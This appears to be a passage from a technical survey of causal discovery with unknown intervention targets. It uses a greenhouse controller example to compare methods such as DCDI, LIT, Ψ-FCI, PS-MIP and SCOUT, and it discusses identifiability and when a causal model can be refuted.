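If the penalty is too high, the agent misses the weakest direct effects first, and those may well be the ones it did not intend. In the greenhouse, with Gaussian distributions and the true graph, turning on the switch for moisture improves the fit by 0.69. The improvement is 0.22 for tap pressure and 0 for growth. Any positive λ_R therefore keeps growth off the list of direct effects, but a λ_R of 0.3 would also leave out tap pressure while keeping moisture.

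Brouillard and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and small enough values for both penalties, the highest score belongs to the right equivalence class and the right targets. Their proof assumes essentially the same strong faithfulness condition, no hidden common causes, no loops, and networks flexible enough to represent the true distributions. It also assumes that the learner knows which data came from the no-op. A biologist with data from several laboratories may not know this, but an agent can record when it did nothing.

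DCDI may not find the highest score. It replaces every arrow and every switch with a probability and adjusts them all by gradient descent, which can get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. In 2020, Brouillard and colleagues found that when the targets were hidden, DCDI generally recovered graphs of 10 and 20 variables better than UT-IGSP, except for sparse graphs with linear rules. They also ran it on up to 100 variables and on up to a million samples. *PACER* (2026), a method for large data sets, still assumes the targets are known. Its appendix describes how to add DCDI's switches, though they might make the gradients noisier.

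### Finding the disturbances first

*Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (Yang, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2023) presents LIT, an algorithm that finds the variables an action hits directly without learning the whole graph. It applies to actions that change the noise in a variable's rule but not the way the variable responds to its causes. This includes the greenhouse button, which is a shift, but not the fertiliser.

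LIT first trains a neural network to identify which action produced a set of readings. Only the noises that differ between actions help with this. LIT can recover those noises from the trained network, but not their scale or which variable each belongs to. Recovering them requires at least one more data set than there are targets, unless further assumptions are made about the rules. The greenhouse has two targets and so needs at least three data sets, but presses and no-ops provide only two. The controller would need a second button that disturbs moisture and pressure differently.

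LIT then matches the recovered noises to variables by listing the noises each variable depends on. Tap pressure depends on one noise that affects nothing else, so tap pressure is a target. Moisture and growth both depend on the other noise, which can enter at no more than one of them. Growth no longer depends on that noise when the controller holds moisture fixed, but moisture still depends on it when the controller holds growth fixed, so the noise enters at moisture.

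The number of independence tests LIT runs grows with the number of targets times the square of the number of variables. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, LIT needed at most 80 tests, while PreDITEr, a competing method for linear systems, needed up to 30,000 estimates. PreDITEr and another linear method found the targets more accurately than LIT when the data were linear and Gaussian with no hidden common causes. LIT gives a single list of targets for all the data sets together, so an agent with several buttons must run further tests to learn which button hits which variable.

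### Probabilities instead of a single answer

With few trials, the data may not clearly favour one set of targets. A single best answer hides this uncertainty, so an agent worried about its neighbour's tap might prefer to know the probability that the button hits the tap. Eaton and Murphy proposed a Bayesian method for uncertain targets in 2007, before most of the theory about what such data can identify was developed.

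Mascaro and Castelletti (2023), in *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions*, extend this approach to actions that give a variable new causes. Their example is a city that restricts car traffic according to the air quality at the start of the week. The policy makes air quality a new cause of traffic, so it is neither a hard intervention nor a soft one in the usual sense.

Their method assigns a prior probability to each combination of a graph, a set of targets and the targets' new parents. It then updates this probability according to how well the combination fits the data, averaging over the unknown weights and noise levels. They choose the priors so that two combinations that could not be distinguished by any data fit equally well in this calculation. There are too many combinations to list, so the program takes a random walk through them, proposing a small change at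 each step and accepting or rejecting it. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the time spent at each combination is proportional to its probability. The share of time spent at combinations in which the button hits the tap is therefore an estimate of the probability that the button hits the tap.

The walk has to be long enough to visit the plausible combinations, and the probabilities depend on the priors. The method also assumes the noises are independent, so, like UT-IGSP and DCDI, it does not account for hidden common causes.

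### Hidden common causes

If the controller has no light sensor, sunshine can mislead the test for targets, because it dries the soil and also helps the plants. For example, if sunshine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each unit lowers moisture by 1 and raises growth by 0.5, then growth in rounds with moisture X1 averages 0.25 X1 after a no-op and 0.25 X1 + 0.5 after a press. The button still affects growth only through moisture, but if the soil is no wetter than usual despite a press, the day was probably sunny, and the sun has helped the plants. Growth therefore differs between presses and no-ops both overall and among rounds with the same moisture, so the test wrongly counts it as a target. The randomised comparison of averages is still correct and gives an effect on growth of +1.

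Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues developed an algorithm for this situation, Ψ-FCI, in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*. They worked out which pairs of a graph and a list of targets fit the same collection of distributions when hidden variables may influence several of the measured ones. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the algorithm tests for independences within each data set and for distributions that stay the same between data sets, then returns everything the results allow. From this the agent can list candidates, which include all the true targets among the measured variables but may include others. In the sunny greenhouse, growth would be on the list. If there are no hidden common causes, the list is exact.

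Ψ-FCI needs a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of variables. It also assumes that actions do not change the hidden common causes, so it would not cover a button that also lowered a sunshade. LIT can handle that case, but it too returns only a list of candidates, and it needs additional assumptions to recover the noises. When actions do not change the hidden causes, LIT's list is never longer than Ψ-FCI's and can be shorter. In an example from Yang and colleagues with three measured variables and two true targets, Ψ-FCI lists all three variables, while LIT lists only the two targets. LIT would not rule out growth as a direct target in the sunny greenhouse either, because growth and moisture depend on the same recovered noise and holding moisture fixed does not separate them.

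An agent that wants to avoid side effects is safer listing too many variables than too few. Listing too many leaves it somewhat less able to predict, because it cannot apply a variable's old rule to the new situation while it suspects that the action has changed that rule.

### Recent experiments

Greedy searches and gradient descent can stop short of the best score. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* introduces PS-MIP, a method for linear Gaussian systems and hard interventions that can prove it has found the best score. For each variable, it tries every candidate parent set with every possible choice of which actions hit the variable. It fits one shared regression to the data from the actions that miss, and only a variance to the data from each action that hits, because a hard intervention removes the parents' influence. It keeps the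 best-scoring choice of actions for each parent set. A solver then picks one parent set per variable to get the best total score without creating a loop.

With ten candidate parents and five actions, there are 32,768 possible combinations of parents and targeting actions for a single variable, and each further parent or action doubles the number. The 2026 experiments used 60 simulated systems of 10, 20 or 30 variables, each with 1,000 samples from the no-op and 200 from each of five actions. PS-MIP proved that its answer was the best possible in 126 of 180 runs, compared with 34 for a direct version of the same optimisation. PS-MIP typically took more than an hour on the larger and denser systems. It found targets with fewer false alarms than UT-IGSP in dense graphs, and the gap was smaller in sparse ones. DCDI and a Bayesian method, BaCaDI, produced no usable result within the one-hour limit,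 so DCDI's earlier runs with 100 variables are little evidence of how practical it is when computing time is short.

The same team also tested the algorithms on public data from a light tunnel, a real device with a red, green and blue lamp and sensors for current and light. The device's creators had programmed the brightness of green to depend on red and that of blue to depend on green, and had then broken these dependences by setting one colour at a time independently. The algorithms received 40,000 measurements in four groups. The no-op group was labelled, but the colour changed in each of the other groups was not. PS-MIP found all 23 true arrows with 4 false ones, while UT-IGSP produced at least 7 false ones. This is a good test of learning the graph with hidden targets, but the team reported how well PS-MIP identified the targets only for the simulations. PS-MIP is also unsuitable for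 the greenhouse button. The button shifts averages without cutting any arrows, but PS-MIP's model gives every variable a mean of zero under every action.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*, train a new model for each data set. Their method, TICL, uses the enlarged table with a column for each action. A random walk collects graphs that could plausibly have produced the table, and TICL generates artificial data from each one, so the correct graph for that data is known. It uses these data to train one classifier to recognise which pairs of variables have an arrow between them and another to help work out the directions. It then applies both classifiers to the real table, where an arrow from an action's column to a variable means that the action hits that variable directly.

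They tested TICL on 14 standard benchmark networks, the largest with more than 100 variables, using soft interventions that each hit one variable. TICL found the targets perfectly in five networks and had F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.90 in the other nine. UT-IGSP matched TICL on one small network, but it scored at most 0.50 on the others and crashed on three. An existing graph-learning algorithm, run on the same enlarged table, had the second-best average rank, with scores from 0.23 to 1.00. TICL so far works only with variables that take a limited number of values, so a controller would have to sort its moisture readings into categories such as dry, normal and wet.

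All these methods exclude loops, which are common in nature. For example, bigger plants drink more, so growth can also lower moisture. If each unit of growth lowered moisture by 0.4, then after a press the greenhouse would settle with moisture up by 1.67 instead of 2, and growth up by 0.83 instead of 1. In *SCOUT*, Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri (2026) treat the readings as snapshots of a system that has settled in this way. Like DCDI, their method fits neural networks with a learned switch for each action and variable, and penalises the number of targets. It restricts the networks so that a disturbance shrinks as it travels round a loop, which guarantees that the system settles at a single point. They prove that the best score gives the right targets, again assuming a form of faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

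In their main simulations, ten variables influenced one another in loops, and each of ten actions hit one variable. Some actions shifted the mean of the noise, some changed its scale, and some reversed the sign of the variable's response to its causes. They compared their method with BACKSHIFT, an older method that assumes linear rules and shifted noise. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every true target above every other variable and about 0.1 for random guesses.

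| What the action changes | Noise | SCOUT | BACKSHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the noise | Gaussian | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mean of the noise | exponential | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mean of the noise | Gumbel | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Scale of the noise | Gaussian | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scale of the noise | exponential | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Scale of the noise | Gumbel | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Response to causes | Gaussian | 0.26 | 0.26 |
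| Response to causes | exponential | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Response to causes | Gumbel | 0.61 | 0.42 |

SCOUT kept its perfect score for shifts with up to 70 variables, where BACKSHIFT's score fell to 0.03 or less. Both did badly when the action changed how a variable responded to its causes. Turkoglu and colleagues explain that such changes altered the distribution of the data much less than the others did, and that 1,000 samples per action were too few to compensate. The fertiliser is an action of this kind, so an agent using these methods is more likely to notice that it has drained a neighbour's tap than that it has changed how the plants respond to water.

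The team also tried a simulator of gene activity, in which each action switched off one of ten genes. SCOUT scored 0.98 at finding the switched-off genes, against 0.43 for BACKSHIFT. The team then used real measurements from 218,331 melanoma cells. Nobody knows the true graph for these cells, so the team could only check how well each method predicted unseen data. SCOUT predicted it better than the methods it was compared with, which is encouraging but does not show that it found the right causes.

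## When do the data fit more than one account of what changed?

Two causal models can fit the same data equally well but differ in which variables an action changes directly. For example, Squires and colleagues describe an intervention that halves the weight between two variables without changing the distribution of either. We can picture this in a second greenhouse, where X1 is again moisture and X2 is growth, and the controller has a spray but does not know how it works.

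### Two models of one spray

In model A, moisture drives growth and the spray changes the rule for growth. In model B, growth drives moisture and the spray changes the rule for moisture. With N(m, v) standing for a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the rules are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | X1 ~ N(0, 1) | X2 ~ N(0, 2) |
| Effect under the no-op | X2 ~ N(X1, 1) | X1 ~ N(0.5 X2, 0.5) |
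| Effect under the spray | X2 ~ N(0.5 X1, 1.75) | X1 ~ N(0.25 X2, 0.875) |

If a cause with variance v drives an effect with weight w, and the noise has variance s, then the effect has variance w²v + s and its covariance with the cause is wv. Under model A, moisture always has variance 1, and for growth

no-op: variance 1² · 1 + 1 = 2, covariance 1 · 1 = 1

spray: variance 0.5² · 1 + 1.75 = 2, covariance 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

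Under model B, growth always has variance 2, and for moisture

no-op: variance 0.5² · 2 + 0.5 = 1, covariance 0.5 · 2 = 1

spray: variance 0.25² · 2 + 0.875 = 1, covariance 0.25 · 2 = 0.5

All the means are 0. Means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution of two variables, so the models give the same distribution for everything the controller can record, with or without the spray.

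A randomised comparison gives an effect of 0 on both the average and the variance of each variable. These results are correct whichever model is true. The spray's effect appears only in the covariance.

Suppose the controller gets a hose that sets moisture to exactly 2, and has never used it. Model A predicts that growth will average 2, while Model B predicts 0 because it assumes moisture has no influence on growth. If X2 were the pressure at a neighbour's tap instead of plant growth, the controller would not know whether the hose had a large side effect or none. A few rounds with the hose would show which, but any effect on the neighbour would already have happened.

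Direct I-faithfulness, the assumption that makes targets identifiable, fails here whichever model is true. The test for targets identifies neither variable as a target, because neither variable's marginal distribution changes. But the covariance does change, which an action with no targets could not cause, so the controller can tell that the assumption has failed. If it also knew that the spray acts on growth, it could choose model A.

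The example depends on the noise variance being exactly 1.75. If it were 1.7, growth under the spray would have variance 1.95 instead of 2, and model B would fit only if the spray acted on growth as well as moisture. But the controller would need about 25,000 trials of each action for that difference to reach two standard errors. Some actions also produce the coincidence by design. If a worker moves the plants to new beds at random, moisture and growth each keep their distribution, but the covariance between them falls to 0. The controller cannot tell from the data whether the worker changed the growth in each bed or the moisture around each plant.

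### Hidden common causes

In the sunny greenhouse, where sunshine dries the soil and helps the plants, the test wrongly listed growth as a direct target of the button. The controller could build a complete model that includes this mistake. In the true model, a press adds 2 to moisture and nothing directly to growth, and each unit of moisture adds 0.5 to growth. In the mistaken model, sunshine has no effect, a press adds 2 to moisture and 0.5 directly to growth, and each unit of moisture adds only 0.25 to growth. With noise variances of 2 for moisture and 1.125 for growth, the mistaken model gives exactly the same distribution of moisture and growth as the true one, for both presses and no-ops.

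In both models, the button raises growth by 1. But a hose that raises moisture by 2 and changes nothing else would add 1 to growth in the true model and 0.5 in the mistaken one.

Assuming causal sufficiency, meaning that there are no hidden common causes, would leave only one model, but here it would be the wrong one. A light sensor would be a better remedy. Knowing that the button acts on moisture and not directly on growth would also be enough, because the controller could then divide the button's effect on growth by its effect on moisture to get the correct weight, 1/2 = 0.5.

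*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an action on X1 alone can distinguish X1 causing X2 from a hidden cause being their only link. If X1 causes X2, the action changes the distribution of X2 but not its distribution at a given value of X1. If only a hidden cause links them, the distribution of X2 stays the same, but its distribution at a given value of X1 changes. This second pattern would also appear if X2 caused X1, so the agent also needs to act on X2, which changes X1 only if X2 causes it.

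### No record of doing nothing

Squires and colleagues assume throughout that no-op data are available. Most agents can get them by waiting, but the controller of a ventilation system may have to run its fans at some speed all the time. Suppose a greenhouse controller must press one of two buttons in every round, and the gauge on the neighbour's tap averages 4 after the first button and 2 after the second. If the gauge would average 5 with neither button pressed, the effects are −1 and −3, but if it would average 2, they are +2 and 0. The controller can identify the difference between the two effects, but not the side effect of either button.

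Without no-op data, it is also harder to tell which variable causes which. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* considers an action that cuts one of two variables off from its causes. If the agent knows that the action hit X1, and X1 and X2 still vary together, then X1 must cause X2. If the agent does not know the target, it could also be that X2 causes X1 and the action hit X2. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives the opposite case, in which the action makes the two variables independent. Either X2 causes X1 and the action hit X1, or X1 causes X2 and the action hit X2. No-op data usually settle this second case, because the action changes the distribution of the variable it hit but not the distribution of that variable's cause. An algorithm that only tests for independence would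 miss this change.

An agent without no-op data can learn part of the graph if, for every variable, at least one of its actions leaves that variable's rule unchanged. *Causal Network Learning* describes a method that learns a separate graph from the data for each action, then merges them, keeping every link that appears in any of them. With large samples, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, the merged graph correctly shows which variables are directly linked. It also shows the direction of the links wherever two unlinked causes share an effect. To recover the ordinary level of the tap, the agent would need a further assumption, for example that most of its buttons do not affect the tap, so that the reading most buttons share is the ordinary one.

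### Targets that vary from trial to trial

Suppose a faulty button raises moisture by 4 on a random half of presses and lowers the neighbour's pressure by 2 on the other half. Its average effects are +2 on moisture and −1 on pressure, the same as the original button's. But moisture and pressure now vary together across presses, because pressure falls only when moisture doesn't rise.

A controller that assumes every press does the same thing can also explain this, by supposing that a press makes moisture erratic and makes pressure depend on moisture. This explanation fits perfectly, because any joint distribution of two variables is the distribution of one times the distribution of the other given the first. It also predicts that holding moisture at 4 during a press would keep the neighbour's pressure normal. In fact the pressure would still fall by 2 half the time, so the controller would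 flood the soil without protecting the neighbour.

The controller could avoid this mistake by assuming that a press never creates a new arrow. With no hidden common causes, moisture and pressure could then vary together only if the targets varied. A record of which valve opened on each press would be more reliable. Choo and colleagues assume the experimenter has such a record, and Kumar and Sinha give conditions under which it isn't needed.

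Pooling data from several experiments creates a similar mixture, even if each experiment has fixed targets. *Causal Network Learning* suggests pooling when the experiments are too small to analyse separately, but shows only that the pooled data can correctly recover some local parts of the graph. Its method relearns the graph from random subsets of the experiments and counts how often each link reappears, to judge how far to trust that link.

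### Cases that someone has selected

*When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) describes an imaginary trial that admits only patients with Alzheimer's disease. In the general population, blood glucose and a hearing score are independent, each spread evenly between 1 and 2. Both contribute to the disease, and the trial admits only people whose two numbers add up to at least 3. The treatment lowers glucose by 0.5 and does not change hearing.

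To enter the trial, an untreated patient with a glucose level of 1.4 must have a hearing score of at least 1.6, so the average hearing score among such patients is 1.8. A treated patient with the same glucose level started at 1.9 and needed a hearing score of only 1.1, so the average is 1.55. Hearing has the same overall distribution in both groups, but a different distribution at a given glucose level. From this pattern, a standard algorithm would infer an action on glucose in a world where hearing affects glucose. A doctor who believed that might expect a hearing aid to change a patient's blood sugar. Comparing the group averages still gives the correct effects for the patients in the trial, −0.5 for glucose and 0 for hearing.

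In the paper's other example, shrubs attract birds, birds eat pests, and an ecologist studies only fields that already have many pests. Among fields with equally many birds, the number of shrubs is related to the number of pests only after the ecologist plants more shrubs. No standard graph fits the data from both before and after the planting, so the ecologist at least has a sign that something is wrong.

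The proposed remedy is a graph that includes each affected variable twice, once as it was before the action, when selection took place, and once as it is afterwards. The accompanying algorithm recovers the causal relations and the selection up to an equivalence class, without being told which variables the action targets.

Selection after the action does more harm, because it can bias even the comparison of averages. Luo and colleagues mention laboratories that keep only the cells that pass quality control after a genetic change, and trials that analyse only participants who completed more than 80 per cent of their visits. Suppose soil is wet or dry and a neighbour's pressure is high or low, each with probability one half and independently. A faulty logger saves a round only if the soil is wet or the pressure is high. Among the saved no-op rounds, pressure is high two-thirds of the time.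 If the controller uses a hose that always wets the soil, the logger saves every round, and pressure is high half the time. The hose therefore appears to lower the neighbour's pressure, although it has no effect on it.

The wet rounds alone do not reveal the error, because pressure is high in half of them with or without the hose, as it would be if moisture affected pressure. The simplest solution is to keep every round. When that is impossible, Luo and colleagues use the fact that under selection, an action on either variable seems to change the other, whereas if moisture really affected pressure, an action on pressure alone would leave moisture unchanged. Their algorithm, F-FCI, combines such patterns to distinguish selection from causation, even when there are hidden common causes.

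### Variables the agent has to learn

An agent with a camera gets pixels instead of readings for moisture and pressure, and has to learn from the pixels which variables there are. Learning variables this way is called causal representation learning. Researchers usually assume that the raw observations are a fixed function of a few hidden variables, and that actions change the variables but not the function. They then ask whether the data determine the variables and the arrows between them.

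No-op data alone do not determine which variables the agent should use. Suppose moisture and pressure are independent and both follow N(0, 1). Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent, follow N(0, 1) and contain the same information, so the no-op data do not favour either pair. But an action that only lowers pressure has one direct target in the original pair and two in the new one. The agent therefore cannot list the action's direct targets until it has chosen its variables.

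*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) studies an easier version of the problem, in which the agent knows the causal graph but not how the variables produce the readings. If the agent also knows which variable each intervention targets, it can recover every variable from no-op data and one hard intervention per variable that sets the variable to random values. Each intervention must change the variable's distribution throughout its range. The agent learns each variable only up to a change of scale, so it might recover the logarithm of the pressure instead of the pressure itself. With soft interventions, each recovered variable may still be a mixture of the true one and the variables upstream of it. The data are not enough if the agent skips the intervention on any variable that has causes.

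Liang and colleagues prove that if the targets are completely unknown, the variables are not identifiable, however many interventions the agent makes. Their example is a graph of clouds, a sprinkler, rain and wet grass, in which five interventions hit the clouds twice and each of the other variables once. An agent that knows nothing about the targets cannot rule out that the interventions hit the sprinkler once, the rain once, the grass three times and the clouds never. If it is possible that no intervention hit either of two variables, the agent can mix those two together without contradicting any data. More interventions do not help, because they might all have hit the same variable. Liang and colleagues conclude that every variable must be hit at least once for the variables to be identifiable.

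The positive results for unknown interventions do not contradict the negative result, because they require this coverage. In their setting, the agent does not know which action intervened on which variable, but it knows that its actions together intervened on all of them.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, let the agent be ignorant of the graph as well. With two variables, it needs no-op data and one hard intervention on each variable, in an unknown order. The old and new rules must also not match in a way that would require fine-tuning. For more variables, their theorem asks for two different hard interventions on each. The agent must know which two data sets belong together, perhaps because it used the same button at two settings, but it does not need to know what the button hits. It also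 does not need no-op data.

The greenhouse button only shifts the noise in a variable's rule. If every action did that, the agent could fit the data equally well by treating the noises themselves as the variables, with no arrows between them. The requirement for hard interventions is meant to exclude this second account.

Even in the best case, the recovered variables have no units. von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the agent therefore cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, though it can identify how strongly one variable influences another. It might learn that its button changes some variable that strongly affects another, but it could not learn that the neighbour has lost one unit of water pressure unless someone connected the variable to a gauge.

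Real actions often hit several variables at once. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, allow this if the raw readings are a linear function of the variables. They write each action as a list with a 1 for each variable it hits and a 0 for each it misses. For n variables, the agent needs no-op data and n actions whose lists are linearly independent, which means that no list is a weighted sum of the others. Three actions on three variables might have the lists

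(1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1)

No action hits just one variable, but the first list plus the third minus the second is (2, 0, 0), which isolates the first variable. The method combines the data in a similar way, without knowing the lists. For each action, it estimates how the slope of the log-density differs from the no-op. This difference is the sum of contributions from the variables the action hit. The method then searches for combinations of these differences that separate the variables. The lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) also cover every variable, but the third is the sum of the other two, so the theorem does not apply.

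Hard interventions then identify the variables and the arrows between them if the noise is additive and faithfulness holds for direct links. Soft interventions identify each variable only up to a mixture with its ancestors. Both results assume that a variable's rule changes in the same way every time an action intervenes on it, so they would not cover two buttons that lower the neighbour's pressure by different amounts.

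In simulations with hard interventions, 100,000 samples per action and 10 raw readings, the method made an average of 0.75 mistakes in the graph when the true graph had four variables and about 3 arrows, and 9.7 when it had eight variables and about 14 arrows. A graph with that many mistakes would be a poor guide to the side effects of a new action, though Varici and colleagues describe this performance as reasonable. The method recovered the variables themselves better, with an average correlation of 0.87 with the true ones.

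An agent may be able to learn the arrows without recovering the variables. Jiang and Aragam do this without assuming a particular form for the rules or the readings, or knowing how many hidden variables there are. They need no-op data and one hard intervention on each hidden variable, again with unknown targets. Their method also requires the hidden variables to have detectable effects on the pattern of independence among the readings. It recovers the graph except for the direction of certain arrows that are not connected to the rest of it.

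The table lists what the agent can still learn in each of these situations. It assumes that a coin decides when the agent acts.

| What the agent does not know | What it can identify about actions it has tried | What it cannot predict about untried actions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two models of the spray is true | The whole distribution of moisture and growth, with and without the spray | Whether setting moisture to 2 makes growth average 2 or 0 |
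| Whether a hidden cause links its variables | The average effect of the button, including +1 on growth | Whether a hose would add 1 or 0.5 to growth |
| What happens when it does nothing | Differences between one action and another | What would change if it stopped acting |
| Which variables each trial hits | The average effect over many trials | What a press does while it holds moisture at 4 |
| How selection before the action shaped its cases | The average effect on the selected cases | The effect on other cases, or of acting on a different variable |
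| How selection after the action shaped its records | Differences between the saved records, which may not be effects of the action | Any effect that it infers from arrows in those records |
| Which variables lie behind its raw readings | How each action changes the raw readings | The size of an effect in real units, or any effect on a variable that it cannot separate from the others |

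## Can experience refute a causal model if its targets are open to revision?

The two models of the spray predict different effects from a hose. A few trials with the hose should show which model is right, but only if the hose acts on moisture alone. Suppose growth averages 0 after the hose has set moisture to 2, as model B predicts. A controller that believes model A can keep that model by deciding that the hose also lowered growth directly.

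Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, trace this difficulty to the difference between actions and interventions. An intervention replaces the rules for some of a model's variables, while an action happens in the world and produces a distribution of readings. The model implies nothing about an action until somebody decides which intervention, if any, the action counts as. Jørgensen et al. call the rule for deciding this an interpretation, and point out that researchers often leave it unstated.

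### A defence that always works

Their paper opens with a dialogue between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which both average 0. Their variances are 1 and 2 and their covariance is 1, the same figures as for moisture and growth in the spray example. Omar is sure there is no hidden common cause, but does not know whether A causes B or B causes A. Sofia is sure A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5, and predicts that A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

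Omar does something, after which B averages 0 with a variance of 7. Sofia points out that B is not 5, so he tries something else. Now B is always 5, but A is always 1, which contradicts her prediction. She replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well. On his next attempt, B is always 5 and A has its old distribution, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

But she accepted a procedure as "setting B to 5" only if it left A's distribution alone. So she predicted only that if B is always 5 and A's distribution stays the same, then B will be 5 and A will have its old distribution. That is true whichever of them is the cause. Someone who believed that B causes A could defend that view in the same way. On that model, setting B to 5 should give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. When Omar's last attempt gave a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they could reply that Omar had changed A too.

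### The circular interpretation

Sofia applies the standard definition of an intervention, under which an action counts as a particular intervention if it gives the targets the new rules, leaves every other rule as it was, and creates no dependence that the graph excludes. The joint distribution is the product of the rules, so any action that meets these conditions produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts. An action that produces any other distribution doesn't count as that intervention, so it can't contradict the prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues call this interpretation circular. Under it, every model that fits the no-op data passes every possible experiment, whichever way its arrows point.

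They then ask what a better interpretation would look like. They assume that an action counts as an intervention only if it gives the targets the rules that the intervention specifies. They add four further requirements, which the table lists in plain words with a short name for each.

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matching | If an action produces the same distribution as an intervention, it counts as that intervention. |
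| Single meaning | An action does not count as two interventions that predict different distributions. |
| Fixed meaning | Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration. |
| No new dependence | An action that creates a dependence the graph excludes does not count as an intervention. |

Each requirement seems reasonable, but together they imply that any interpretation that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d. Since the action creates no new dependence, its distribution fits the graph, so some intervention b reproduces that distribution exactly, if necessary by changing every rule. If b is added to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by matching and still counts as d by fixed meaning. Single meaning then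 requires b and d to predict the same distribution, so d predicts exactly what happened and the model cannot have been wrong.

### Allowing only perfect interventions

Refutation is possible only if an interpretation gives up at least one requirement. One such interpretation gives up matching and treats an action only as a perfect (or hard) intervention. A variable that still depends on its causes after the action is then not a target, even if it responds to them differently. A variable with no causes in the graph is a target if its distribution has changed. Under this interpretation, Sofia could no longer explain away a failed prediction by saying that an action had subtly changed how a variable responds to its causes.

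Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with an example that goes back to Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In it, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers record only the total. In the original version, total cholesterol is medium when one kind is high and the other low. The risk of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. A researcher who is asked what setting the total to medium would do can honestly give both figures or answer "can't tell".

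The newer version uses continuous scores. LDL and HDL are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and

heart disease = 2 · LDL − HDL + noise

The total has variance 2 and its covariance with heart disease is 2 − 1 = 1, so a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease fits the no-op data with a weight of 1/2. This model predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the heart disease score by 0.5. But an action that raises LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, and an action that raises HDL by 1 lowers the score by 1. Heart disease still depends on the total after either action, so it doesn't count as a target, and either result refutes the model. The researchers don't need to know that there are two kinds of cholesterol to refute it. Under the circular interpretation, they could keep the model by saying that the action had also changed the rule for heart disease.

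The same interpretation refutes the reversed greenhouse model, in which growth drives moisture. After a press, moisture still depends on growth, so only growth and tap pressure count as targets. The reversed model then predicts that moisture will rise by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, but it rises by 2. The true model passes this test but fails if the controller uses the button and the fertiliser together. Growth still depends on moisture, so the rule for growth has to count as unchanged, and the true model predicts that growth will rise by 1 when it actually rises by 1.6. Allowing only perfect interventions can therefore refute a model whose graph is correct, because the world also contains soft interventions.

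### Other ways out

Another interpretation gives up single meaning and counts an action as every intervention that correctly describes the new rules of that intervention's targets, even if the action also changed other rules. A press then counts as an intervention on moisture alone, which should leave the neighbour's tap unchanged. But the pressure falls by 1, so the true model fails again. In general, a model is safe under this interpretation if every action has a single target.

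Jørgensen and colleagues also construct a case in which this interpretation favours the reverse causal direction. Two variables are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 60 per cent of the time. In the original model, the first causes the second, and every available action changes the rules for both variables. For example, one action sets the second variable to 1 and makes the first equal 1 with probability 0.6. If the second variable causes the first, each action needs only one target. The reversed model therefore passes every test, while the original fails.

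A third proposal is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. If people in a study of smoking also take up rigorous exercise to protect their hearts, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone. Taking up smoking without the exercise would have been simpler, so only that would count. But someone has to define simplicity. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with three positions on the left, two with a reward and one with a penalty. A model predicts a reward two-thirds of the time for going left. It passes if the simplest way to go left is to pick a position at random, but fails if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, which always leads to the penalty.

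Giving up either of the remaining requirements helps less. The interpretation that gives up only fixed meaning is artificial, constructed to show that the other requirements do not imply fixed meaning. Giving up only the ban on new dependences still leaves no way to refute a model whose graph joins every pair of variables, because such a graph rules out no dependence.

### Rules for a controller that revises its targets

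Suppose the greenhouse controller can revise its targets after any surprise. When it found that the button lowered the pressure at the neighbour's tap, it correctly added the tap to its targets. But a rival controller whose model has growth driving moisture can also fit the readings by listing all three variables as targets. Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss rules for restraining such controllers, so what follows about few targets, constant targets and declared targets is an inference from their definitions.

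The controller could limit the number of targets an action may have. It can keep all four requirements if it considers only interventions with few targets and also requires every action to be one of these interventions. With a limit of two, the button example refutes the reversed model but not the true one. A limit of one would refute both models and a limit of three would refute neither, so the result depends on a number that the data do not determine. Methods such as DCDI instead penalize targets, which only ranks the models. Neither a limit nor a penalty can distinguish the two models of the spray, because each needs one target.

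In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) in effect build a limit into the definition of causal structure. They start from a set of elementary actions and define the structure so that each one changes the rule for only one variable. The greenhouse button would not be elementary unless the controller changed its set of variables, for example by including the valve that the button opens.

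Requiring the same targets on every repeat also keeps all four requirements, because an interpretation already assigns interventions to the button, not to individual presses. The rule prevents excuses such as "this time it must have hit the tap". But it does not distinguish between the rival controllers, because once each has chosen its targets to fit the first thousand presses, both correctly predict the next thousand.

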